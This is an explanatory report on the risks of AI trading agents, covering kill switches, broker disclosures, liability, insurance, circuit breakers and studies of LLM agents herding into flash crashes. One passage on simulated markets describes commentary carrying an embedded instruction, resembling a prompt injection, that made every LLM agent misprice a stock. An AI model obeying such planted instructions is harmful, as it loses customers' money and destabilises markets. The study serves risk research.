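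For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the consultancy Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business executives. Those at banks were more likely than those in any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. This finding covers AI controls in general, not just kill switches and human supervision, and executives who take testing seriously may be more willing to admit that they haven't done enough of it.

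### Drills and written authority

Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch "you haven't tested in production isn't a control". European firms must review and test their shutdown arrangements every year. RTS 6 also requires the yearly stress tests to cover the kill switch, which is sensible because a runaway system may flood the servers that carry the cancellations. Firms must also test whether the staff in charge can reach each other outside trading hours. ESMA's 2026 briefing lists a change to the kill switch's logic among the reasons to consider retesting an algorithm.

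A useful kill switch drill measures every step from the first fault to the confirmed stop. The firm runs a harmless test algorithm that places small orders, then introduces a fault without warning the person on duty. It times how long that person takes to notice, decide and stop the algorithm. Then it checks with the exchange that the orders are gone, waits to see whether a backup copy starts, and compares the remaining positions with its own records. If the drill takes ten minutes and the system can buy $60 million of shares a minute, the firm needs either a faster way to stop it or a position limit that keeps potential losses to an amount the firm can absorb.

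By the rule of three, thirty drills without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one in ten. Engineers can test the automatic part hundreds of times in a separate environment, which gives a much tighter estimate of the software's failure rate but doesn't measure how often people fail.

The other preparation is to write down who may stop the system. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority must exist before an incident, because an AI system can repeat a fault thousands of times while people work out who is in charge. Chabria's list for a written plan also includes what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who informs the regulator and the customers.

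The person on duty should have the authority to stop the system first and investigate afterwards. In the example, stopping it as soon as they notice the alarm, after two minutes, limits the loss to about $2.6 million instead of $15.6 million. If a needless stop costs $20,000, stopping immediately is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real malfunction is above about one in 650. Most raw alerts are far less likely than that to indicate a real malfunction, so software has to filter them before they reach a person who is expected to act. Nine in ten of the alerts that pass the filter may still be false, but stopping is the right decision each time. If a firm reprimands employees for false alarms, they will learn to wait before stopping the system.

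The PRA also expects the written procedure to identify who may restart trading and what they should consider first. Engineers at Knight misunderstood a fault and made it worse by removing the new code from seven working servers. Restarting a system without knowing why it failed also risks making the fault worse, and a trader whose profits depend on the system should not make that decision alone.

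## Disclosure and who bears the loss

Limits and kill switches reduce losses, but someone still has to bear the rest. Many firms settle this in advance by telling customers about the risk and having them accept it. Regulators and investors also need information about the risk, for different purposes.

### What each audience can do with a disclosure

Disclosures help customers decide whether to open an account, how much to put in and how closely to watch it. Customers of an autonomous financial system mainly need to know how much they can lose, what limits apply and whether anyone else is supervising. American brokers must give retail customers a short summary that covers fees, conflicts of interest and whether the firm monitors their investments. Finder reports that Composer, SoFi's automated trading service, tells customers it doesn't monitor individual investments unless it states otherwise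 in writing.

Regulators and exchanges need to trace orders. India's framework for retail algorithms has applied to all brokers since April 1, 2026, eight months later than first planned, because SEBI (2025) gave them more time to change their systems. According to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), every order that a customer's software sends through a broker's programming interface counts as algorithmic and must carry a tag. A registered algorithm has its own identifier, so the exchange can find all its orders and block them if the algorithm malfunctions. Software below the registration threshold carries only a standardised tag, which shows the exchange that a program sent the order, but the exchange presumably has to ask the broker which one. Customers who run an algorithm on their own computer must also connect from a fixed internet address.

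Regulators also learn from incident reports. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. Knight Capital's order router caused its losses in 45 minutes, so a report like this mainly helps protect other firms from the same fault.

Investors can respond to a risk by selling their shares, and lenders by charging more interest. Public companies in the United States must describe their material risks to shareholders. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, Robinhood warns that agents may misinterpret instructions, which could harm its reputation and "expose us to liability". The lenders in the running example could work out a fair charge because they knew the probability and size of their possible loss. Robinhood gives shareholders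 no such figures, and its warning takes up part of two pages in a risk section of nearly 80.

A disclosure can be too vague to be lawful. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) describes the SEC's case against the hedge fund manager BlueCrest. An algorithm managed a significant part of its clients' money and did worse than the firm's human traders, but BlueCrest told clients only in general terms about "quantitative strategies." It settled in 2020 for $170 million.

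Disclosure does not by itself stop a faulty order. Even if Knight had told every customer, regulator and shareholder about the old code on its servers, the router would have sent the same 4 million trades unless someone had acted on the information. Knight's own staff had emails that pointed to the fault, and nobody acted on them.

### What Robinhood's customers accept

Robinhood's disclosures about its trading agents are unusually direct about the risks. On the web page *Put institutional power to work*, the company warns that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and be hard to stop in real time. It writes that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, Adoni (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that customers are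 "solely responsible" for how agents are built and what they do.

Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

Robinhood's web page also advertises agents built into its own app, but the disclosures describe agents that customers connect from outside. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested a built-in agent before its release, suggests the company's approach, though customers' terms may differ. In the agreement, Robinhood accepts that it operates the platform and tools around the model, but it attributes the agent's output to the model's outside supplier and makes the tester responsible for the trades.

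Pausing the agent does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. The agreement also warns that testers who let the agent trade unattended may not see the quotes and disclosures they would see if they placed the trades themselves.

### The argument from consent

Terms like these suggest an argument for why the risk is acceptable:

1. The customer was told about the risk.
2. The customer understood it.
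3. The customer freely agreed to it.
4. Nobody else can lose money.

The argument works best for a small account with a firm cap on losses. Adults may spend $1,000 on lottery tickets or memecoins without explaining why, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't risk the same sum on an agent. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that Coinbase compares its version of agentic trading to handing over a gift card. Someone who does that needs to know only that they could lose the balance, not how it might be misspent. According to Finder, about 200,000 customers have opened agentic accounts at Robinhood, and a ban would take that choice away from them.

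Robinhood tells customers that an agent may misinterpret instructions, but not how often this happens. The same warning would apply to an agent that errs once in ten orders and one that errs once in a million. European brokers that sell contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on prices, must state what percentage of their retail accounts lose money. A similar figure for DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin trial, would be about 84%, the share of accounts that failed to make a profit. Brokers have the records to calculate such a figure for their own customers' agents.

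Most people don't read standard terms. In a study published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits by 48,154 households to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

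Neither study tested financial warnings, and people may read more carefully when their savings are at stake. The main message, that the whole balance could be lost, is also much easier to grasp than a software licence. But regulators have not relied on warnings alone. When ESMA introduced the percentage warning for contracts for difference in 2018, it also capped leverage and barred brokers from letting customers lose more than their account held. Between 74% and 89% of retail accounts were losing money at the time. In Britain, brokers must also consider whether a service produces good outcomes for consumers. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects this duty to make it more complicated to support agents there than in the United States.

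A patient who consents to surgery accepts that it may go wrong even if the surgeon is careful, but does not excuse carelessness. By the same reasoning, a customer's consent covers only the malfunctions that remain after the broker and the agent's developer have taken reasonable care. Robinhood's wording is broader because "all risk" includes errors that someone could easily have prevented.

Customers often can't prevent the losses they bear. Suppose that 1% of 200,000 accounts each lose $1,000 a year to malfunctions, for a total of $2 million. If a safety check costing the broker $500,000 would prevent half of these losses, it would save customers $1 million. But a broker that bears none of the losses would protect only its reputation by paying for the check. It is in the same position as owners with limited liability, except that a contract has shifted the loss to customers. The broker may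 even gain from careless trading. Carolan points out that a firm paid per transaction has a reason to support an agent that trades around the clock.

### Losses the customer can't accept for others

Even a capped account can lose more than its balance. In the earlier example, the agent sells a $100 put option and buys a $95 one as protection, which should limit its loss to $400. If the stock closes at $97 on the day both options expire, the customer may have to buy 100 shares for $10,000, while the protective option expires worthless. If the stock then opens at $80 on Monday, the customer has lost $2,000 on the shares, or $1,900 after counting the $100 received for the options. The broker has to recover any shortfall from the customer and bears it if the customer can't pay. To avoid this, brokers often close such positions before they expire. Robinhood warns that losses on some complex options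 strategies may exceed the original investment.

Other traders can also lose money if a malfunctioning agent misleads them by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. American law bans this practice, called spoofing, but in futures markets the ban depends on intent. LexBlog notes that it is unclear whose intent would count if an autonomous agent did it. It also says Robinhood's "all risk" wording may make the customer responsible for the agent's legal violations. Robinhood's agreement with its testers explicitly makes them fully responsible for manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not the testers intended it. This settles who is responsible as between Robinhood and the testers, but the traders whom the agent misled did not agree to the contract.

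NSE excuses customers who run their own algorithms from its monthly mock trading sessions, explaining that the customer bears the profit or loss and the broker handles risk management. This reasoning is close to the argument from consent. Bearing the profit or loss is a good reason to let customers risk their own money, but it doesn't protect other traders, who depend entirely on the broker's checks.

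Consent is a reasonable ground for letting a customer lose a small balance that involves no borrowing, but a poor one for a leveraged trading firm, whose errors can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Knight's shareholders chose to invest in a trading firm, but the people who got worse prices on August 1, 2012 had no say in how Knight updated its servers.

### Who may have to pay

Suppose a customer tells an outside agent to buy $500 of a stock. The agent buys $5,000, and the price falls by 20% before the customer notices. The loss is $1,000, of which $900 is due to the error.

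The customer will normally bear the loss first. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses whether an agreement binds the user if the agent exceeded its authority, for example by filling gaps in its instructions. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that under brokers' current terms an agent's trades would very likely count as valid. This is sensible from the share seller's point of view, since the seller had no way of knowing about the $500 instruction.

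**The broker** may have to pay if its own software caused the error, for example by sending the order twice. The Securities Exchange Act also voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or its rules, so Robinhood can't escape the market access rule by having customers accept all risk. But a breach of that rule doesn't automatically entitle the customer to compensation, and a $5,000 order from an account with $5,000 in it would be unlikely to breach it.

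The broker faces more liability if a court treats the agent's choice of stock as the broker's recommendation, which must be in the customer's best interest. This is easier to argue when the broker supplies the agent. Carolan asks whether a broker that supports a particular outside agent has implicitly approved it. Robinhood gives set-up instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok on its help page, but says in its terms that it does not recommend the agents customers connect.

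**The agent's developer** may be liable for some of the loss if it promised a safeguard that didn't exist, or if it should have registered with the SEC. Debevoise explains that a developer could count as a broker if its tool places trades for other people, and as an adviser if it is paid for investment advice. Either role would bring duties towards the customer.

**The model's provider** is probably the hardest to hold liable. Providers' standard terms typically limit their liability to a small sum, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability law, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for trading losses.

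LexBlog expects developers, platforms and users to blame one another. A similar dispute, over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for what happens on them, took years of litigation without a definitive answer. In its *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets proposes making the institution that deploys an AI system liable to the consumer, with clear rules for recovering the money from its suppliers. This would help a customer harmed by a broker's own agent, but it would help much less if the customer brought the agent, because the customer arguably deployed it.

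Before anyone can assign the loss, they have to establish what happened. Robinhood's support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, but the accuracy of that comparison depends on the records. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that a defensible system would preserve the original instruction, the data the agent received, the version of the agent that acted, and any warnings or blocks. If the customer wrote the $500 instruction in an outside chat program and didn't keep it, the broker may see only a valid order for $5,000.

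### Two earlier rulings

Lawyers writing in the summer of 2026 still treated liability for LLM trading agents as an open question. Two rulings on simpler software give some idea of how courts may reason.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, which the law firm HFW discusses, a technical fault cut off the crypto exchange Quoine's software from outside prices. Thirteen automated trades then went through at about 250 times the market rate, in favor of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine reversed them the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the reversal broke Quoine's contract, which made completed trades irreversible.

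Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. Since B2C2's program followed fixed rules, the court asked what its programmer had known and intended, and did not find that he had set out to exploit such a mistake. This test is much harder to apply to an LLM agent, because nobody writes its decisions in advance.

The other case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, concerned a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay several hundred dollars, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Better Markets wants this ruling to be the baseline for AI in finance.

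In both cases, the company that ran the faulty system had to pay. The same principle would favour customers who use their broker's agent, but it might work against those who connect their own, because they could count as the operator. Neither ruling binds American courts.

### When exchanges cancel trades

Cancelling a mistaken trade erases the seller's gain along with the buyer's loss, so exchanges are reluctant to do it. American exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, which they judge mainly by how far the price was from a reference price. A firm normally has to ask within 30 minutes. After Knight's malfunction, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight was left with its positions in the rest. The exchanges have since narrowed the grounds for cancellation. European exchanges must be able to cancel or correct trades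 in exceptional cases.

These rules would not cancel the trade by the agent that bought $5,000 of stock instead of $500, because the agent paid the market price. Such trades stand for good reason, since a market maker that sold the shares may already have bought others to replace them, and cancelling the sale would leave it with a position it didn't want. Crypto transfers offer even less protection, because usually no exchange could reverse a payment like the one Pash's agent made.

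### What insurance covers

If an American broker fails and customers' assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. As Finder explains, SIPC doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value, so it doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad purchase at a solvent broker.

Financial firms can buy crime insurance against theft, cyber insurance against attacks, and professional liability insurance against claims by clients. These policies usually exclude the firm's own trading losses, so a theft like Binance's might be covered when an equally large loss from a malfunction like Knight's would not. Insured losses can also exceed the coverage, and Robinhood tells shareholders that its cybersecurity insurance may not be enough to pay for every liability from an incident.

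Researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies have proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a form of cover designed for agents (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Under the standard, a vault holds the agent's fee until someone has verified the work. For tasks such as trading, where the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, the service provider also posts collateral. An underwriter can then charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent fails.

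This would give the provider and the underwriter a financial reason to prevent malfunctions. If malfunctions cost 1% of accounts $1,000 each per year, a fair annual premium would be $10 per account, before the underwriter's own costs. But the researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the main obstacle, and a new agent has little history to estimate it from. An underwriter would also need a reliable way to tell a malfunction from a bad bet, or customers could claim for every trade that lost money.

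## When many automated traders fail together

An insurer that charges $10 a year to cover each of 200,000 agents collects $2 million, enough to pay $1,000 to each of the 2,000 customers whose agents malfunction in a typical year. If one fault hit every agent on the same day, the insurer would owe $200 million. Limits and kill switches have a similar weakness, because a firm designs them for one system that goes wrong while everyone else trades normally.

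### Correlated failure

Failures are correlated if they happen together more often than they would by chance. The systems usually share something, such as a model, a news feed or a strategy. But they may share only the market price, which they all read and move by trading.

Suppose 400 agents each hold 300 shares of a stock that trades at $100. Buyers will take 12,000 shares for every dollar the price falls, and new buyers need a few minutes to arrive. If one agent sells, the price falls by 2.5 cents, and the agent gets $3.75 less than if it had sold everything at $100. If all 400 sell within the same few minutes, their 120,000 shares push the price down to $90. They get an average of $95 a share and lose $600,000 in total, or $1,500 each.

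In general, if *n* agents sell *q* shares each and buyers take *D* shares per dollar,

combined loss = (*n* × *q*)² ÷ (2 × *D*)

The loss grows with the square of the number of agents. Each order is still an ordinary $30,000 sale, which would fall within any sensible limit on price or size.

Testing one agent doesn't reveal whether many will fail together, because its record looks the same whether its faults are independent or shared. If 400 agents each had an independent 1% chance of selling by mistake on a given day, about four would do so on an average day, and 20 would almost never do so on the same day. If all 400 instead shared a fault that struck on 1% of days, the average would still be four mistaken sales a day, but all 400 agents would sell together on the days the fault struck.

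The firm in the running example limited its position to $1 billion because closing it after a malfunction would cost 5%, or $50 million. If firms with similar systems were selling the same shares at the same time and the cost rose to 20%, the firm would lose $200 million. That is more than the $150 million it can lose before it breaks its capital requirement, even though its position would have stayed within the limit.

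Automated traders can fail together even if their firms share no software. In August 2007, several American hedge funds that used statistical models to choose stocks lost heavily within days, while the overall market barely moved. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued that one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of stocks that the other funds' models had also picked.

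### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

In the best-known crash involving automated traders, American share prices fell in one afternoon to about 9% below the previous day's close. Much of the drop happened within minutes, and at the low, nearly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour.

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September. They traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software holds positions for seconds, bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. The reselling raised the volume, so the algorithm sold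 faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined position. Other buyers withdrew. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

CME Group, which runs that exchange, disputed this explanation. It pointed out that the fund's contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was rising again. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the fall with a program that placed large sell orders he didn't intend to execute. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. But he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and how much he contributed is still contested.

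In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors published the most detailed academic study of the 2010 flash crash, using the exchange's own trading records. They found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. If so, a risk manager watching any one of those firms would have seen its software behaving as usual during the crash.

### Circuit breakers and their costs

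A circuit breaker is a trading pause that an exchange imposes on everyone when prices move too far too fast. It gives buyers time to arrive. In the example with 400 agents, suppose trading paused after every 30,000 shares until new buyers had replaced the old ones. The price would never fall below $97.50, and the agents would lose $150,000 instead of $600,000.

American exchanges adopted a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down after the Flash Crash. For most of the day, it keeps a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A separate circuit breaker stops all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker stopped the market four times in March 2020.

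A trading pause also prevents people who need to sell from selling, and it can leave a trader with only half of a hedge in place. On August 24, 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some of these pauses added to the confusion because traders struggled to price funds that held paused stocks.

Fear of a trading halt can also help trigger one, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a market closes for the day if it falls 7%, and it is already down 6%. An investor who needs cash by evening may sell at once, which pushes prices closer to the limit and gives other investors a reason to sell quickly too.

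China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new breaker paused trading for 15 minutes at a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when prices went from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended it that night. The episode suggests that thresholds shouldn't be so close together, but it doesn't prove that the breaker caused the rush to sell. Investors were also selling that week because a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end, among other reasons.

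### How three models react to false news

Wang and Saxena examined what could happen if many traders were LLM agents. They first measured the decisions of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot gave a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the model had either just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer buy, sell or hold.

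The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cut the market value of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

| False report | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
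| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Luna usually held after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and the reason it gave was that the reports needed confirmation.

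Gemini's response to the hacked tweet depended on whether the text named Barack Obama. With his name included, as in the original, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often identified the 2013 hack. It sold 96% of the time when the tweet said "the President" instead. Gemini had apparently recognized the old hoax rather than evaluating the claim, which would not help against a new hoax.

Without a headline, the models behaved less alike. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

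### From decisions to a crash

Wang and Saxena then put agents with these measured habits into a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought faster the further it fell. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The researchers ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

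With no agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, every run crashed whichever model the agents used, and the price fell by about 9.6% on average.

The 400 agents together owned 120,000 shares. When a single seller spread the sale of that many shares over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because each sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within four minutes, faster than buyers could absorb them.

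Some agents also made a crash worse without any false news. In another test, a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%, because the agents sold as their positions lost money. With Gemini agents it fell by 10.8%, and Luna agents had no effect. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%.

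### Which controls worked

The researchers tested an automatic halt that froze all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the model. They also tested hard limits that capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third control let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it.

| 400 DeepSeek agents | Average fall after the fake headline | Average fall with the large outside seller |
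|---|---|---|
| No controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| American pause for single stocks | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *9.2%* |

The halt and the limits together prevented the headline crash and removed the agents' effect on the outside crash. The American pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with a five-minute average, which fell along with the price because the sales were spread over four minutes.

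The outcome depended heavily on what a loss limit did when it triggered. The hard limits stopped an agent from trading and left it with its shares. When the researchers replaced them with stop-losses, which sell the shares at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks grew into price drops of more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, which triggered more sales. A stop-loss may be a reasonable precaution for one small account, but it is dangerous if hundreds of accounts have the same one.

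The automatic halt also has a drawback, because it sometimes stops trading when there is no shock. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents would be frozen for up to 40% of the time. A less sensitive trigger reduced the Gemini figure to 1.5 halts an hour.

### How far real markets differ

The simulation's most doubtful assumption is how much money the agents hold in one stock. Each agent holds $30,000 of it, so 400 agents hold $12 million. The average agentic account at Robinhood contains about $1,700, so about 7,000 of them would have to put everything into the same thinly traded stock to match the simulation. Wang and Saxena note that in a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents would be enough, about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 agents would hold $45 million, or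 18% of the roughly $250 million in all of those accounts. A few professional funds could reach that sum much more easily.

Timing also matters. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 did so in 97%. Spreading the agents across five investing styles reduced crashes with 200 agents from about 90% of runs to 4%, but 400 agents still crashed the market every time. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the headline because all three tended to sell on it.

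The simulated buyers follow a fixed rule and never leave. Real buyers withdrew in 2010, which would make a crash deeper than the simulation suggests. But a real trader who recognised the headline as false might buy far more than the rule allows. The constant presence of buyers also makes the automatic halt look better than it should. Freezing the agents does little harm in the simulation because other traders do most of the buying, but in a market where agents were also the main buyers, the same halt could leave people with no one to trade with.

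The experiment is therefore good evidence for a mechanism, but weak evidence of how many agents it would take to cause a real crash. The likelihood of such a crash depends largely on whether agents from different firms actually make the same trades.

### How alike the models' decisions are

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, who collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three gave a call on the same stock, 97.0% of the results in calm markets were unanimous recommendations to buy, as were 95.6% after the market had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96. The standard formula for the number of independent opinions that three correlated ones are worth is

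3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation)

which gives 1.03. A firm that asked all three models for a second and third opinion would have gained almost nothing.

These figures leave out the days when a model recommended holding, and most of the stocks were in technology. The shared bias was towards buying. Agents that keep buying as prices fall lose money together, but they slow a crash instead of deepening it, at least until they run out of cash.

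Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more alike these remainders tended to be, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others. The researchers express the consequence as

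variance of the average error = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

where *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² the variance of one agent's error and *ρ* the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second doesn't. In their data, even an unlimited number of models would have removed only about half of a single model's variance. With seven models there are just 21 pairs, which overlap, so the link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest.

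Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In the same researchers' simulated market, prices stayed closer to true value as LLM agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same commentary falsely claiming that the stock was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value. With only LLM agents in the market, the average pricing error was then five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so it resembled a prompt injection that reached every agent at once.

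Evidence from real markets mostly concerns people who consult a chatbot. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. During the outages, small investors traded 5.6% less, measures of disagreement among them rose, and the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%. This suggests that ChatGPT had made them trade more alike, though the data don't show who used it or what they asked. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages and finds a benefit to having the chatbot, since prices took in new information more slowly while it was down.

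Several experiments provide evidence against herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI models to repeat a laboratory test in which traders receive private information and can see what others have done. The models followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. However, the test measures only whether traders copy one another. Agents that don't observe each other can still sell at the same time if they interpret the same headline in the same way, a risk that Hansen and Lee leave to other research.

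*Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, presents stronger counterevidence. Its agents had to decide whether to withdraw from an investment fund, where investors do better by leaving early if others are leaving. Models with identical prompts made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. Simple learning algorithms, which are already common in trading, coordinated much better, but when the fund could default, they withdrew too often and made the fund more fragile.

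Variety among models doesn't guarantee stable prices either. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) placed 15 models in small simulated markets. Some kept the price near its true value, and others produced bubbles. Mixed groups sometimes formed bubbles even when only a minority of their members did so on their own, because advanced models that detected a trend followed it for profit.

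These results are compatible, since models seem to agree most when they all receive the same strong signal and least when they must predict what others will do. It is unknown which situation is more common in live markets. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

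Central banks are trying to find out how AI agents could threaten the financial system before the agents become common. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the Bank's financial policy committee judged in April that firms were not yet using agentic tools in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly.

In June the Bank joined Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, in a simulation programme. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says the programme will compare LLM-based portfolio managers with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The partners also plan to study how agents amplify stress and to test interventions. They have not published results. Because the project concerns how managers divide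 money among investments, it may reveal more about slow herding than about a four-minute crash.

Breeden hopes such work can also show whether markets need the guardrail she mentioned in June, which would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not say who would operate it. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents.

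An exchange could act fastest, but it can't see the reasoning behind the orders it receives. Even India's tags identify only the algorithm, not the language model it runs on. A broker may know which model its own agents use, but it sees only its own customers. The model's developer can see requests from thousands of firms at once, but not which answers became orders. Switching off the model would also leave existing orders in the market. A regulator could demand all this information, but would have to combine it within minutes and across borders. In Britain, the Bank of England would also need help from the FCA, which supervises the stock exchanges.

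Establishing the cause of a sharp fall is harder still. The official account of the Flash Crash took nearly five months, and people still dispute it. Suppose faulty AI causes 2% of sharp falls, and a detector correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of 1,000 sharp falls, it would flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. If every flag stopped the AI agents from trading, about five stops in six would be mistakes. A mistaken stop could do real harm if the agents were buying, as Gemini's often did after a fall.

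Acting on visible price moves would be more practical than asking a new authority to diagnose AI in the middle of a crash. Wang and Saxena's automatic halt responds to the price alone, and brokers could apply it to every agent without deciding who or what was at fault. Exchanges could also add a circuit breaker that measures a fall from a fixed starting price, so that the reference price doesn't fall with the market during a four-minute slide. Regulators would still have to decide how many false halts to accept, and find out what happens to a market when its automated buyers and sellers stop at the same time.
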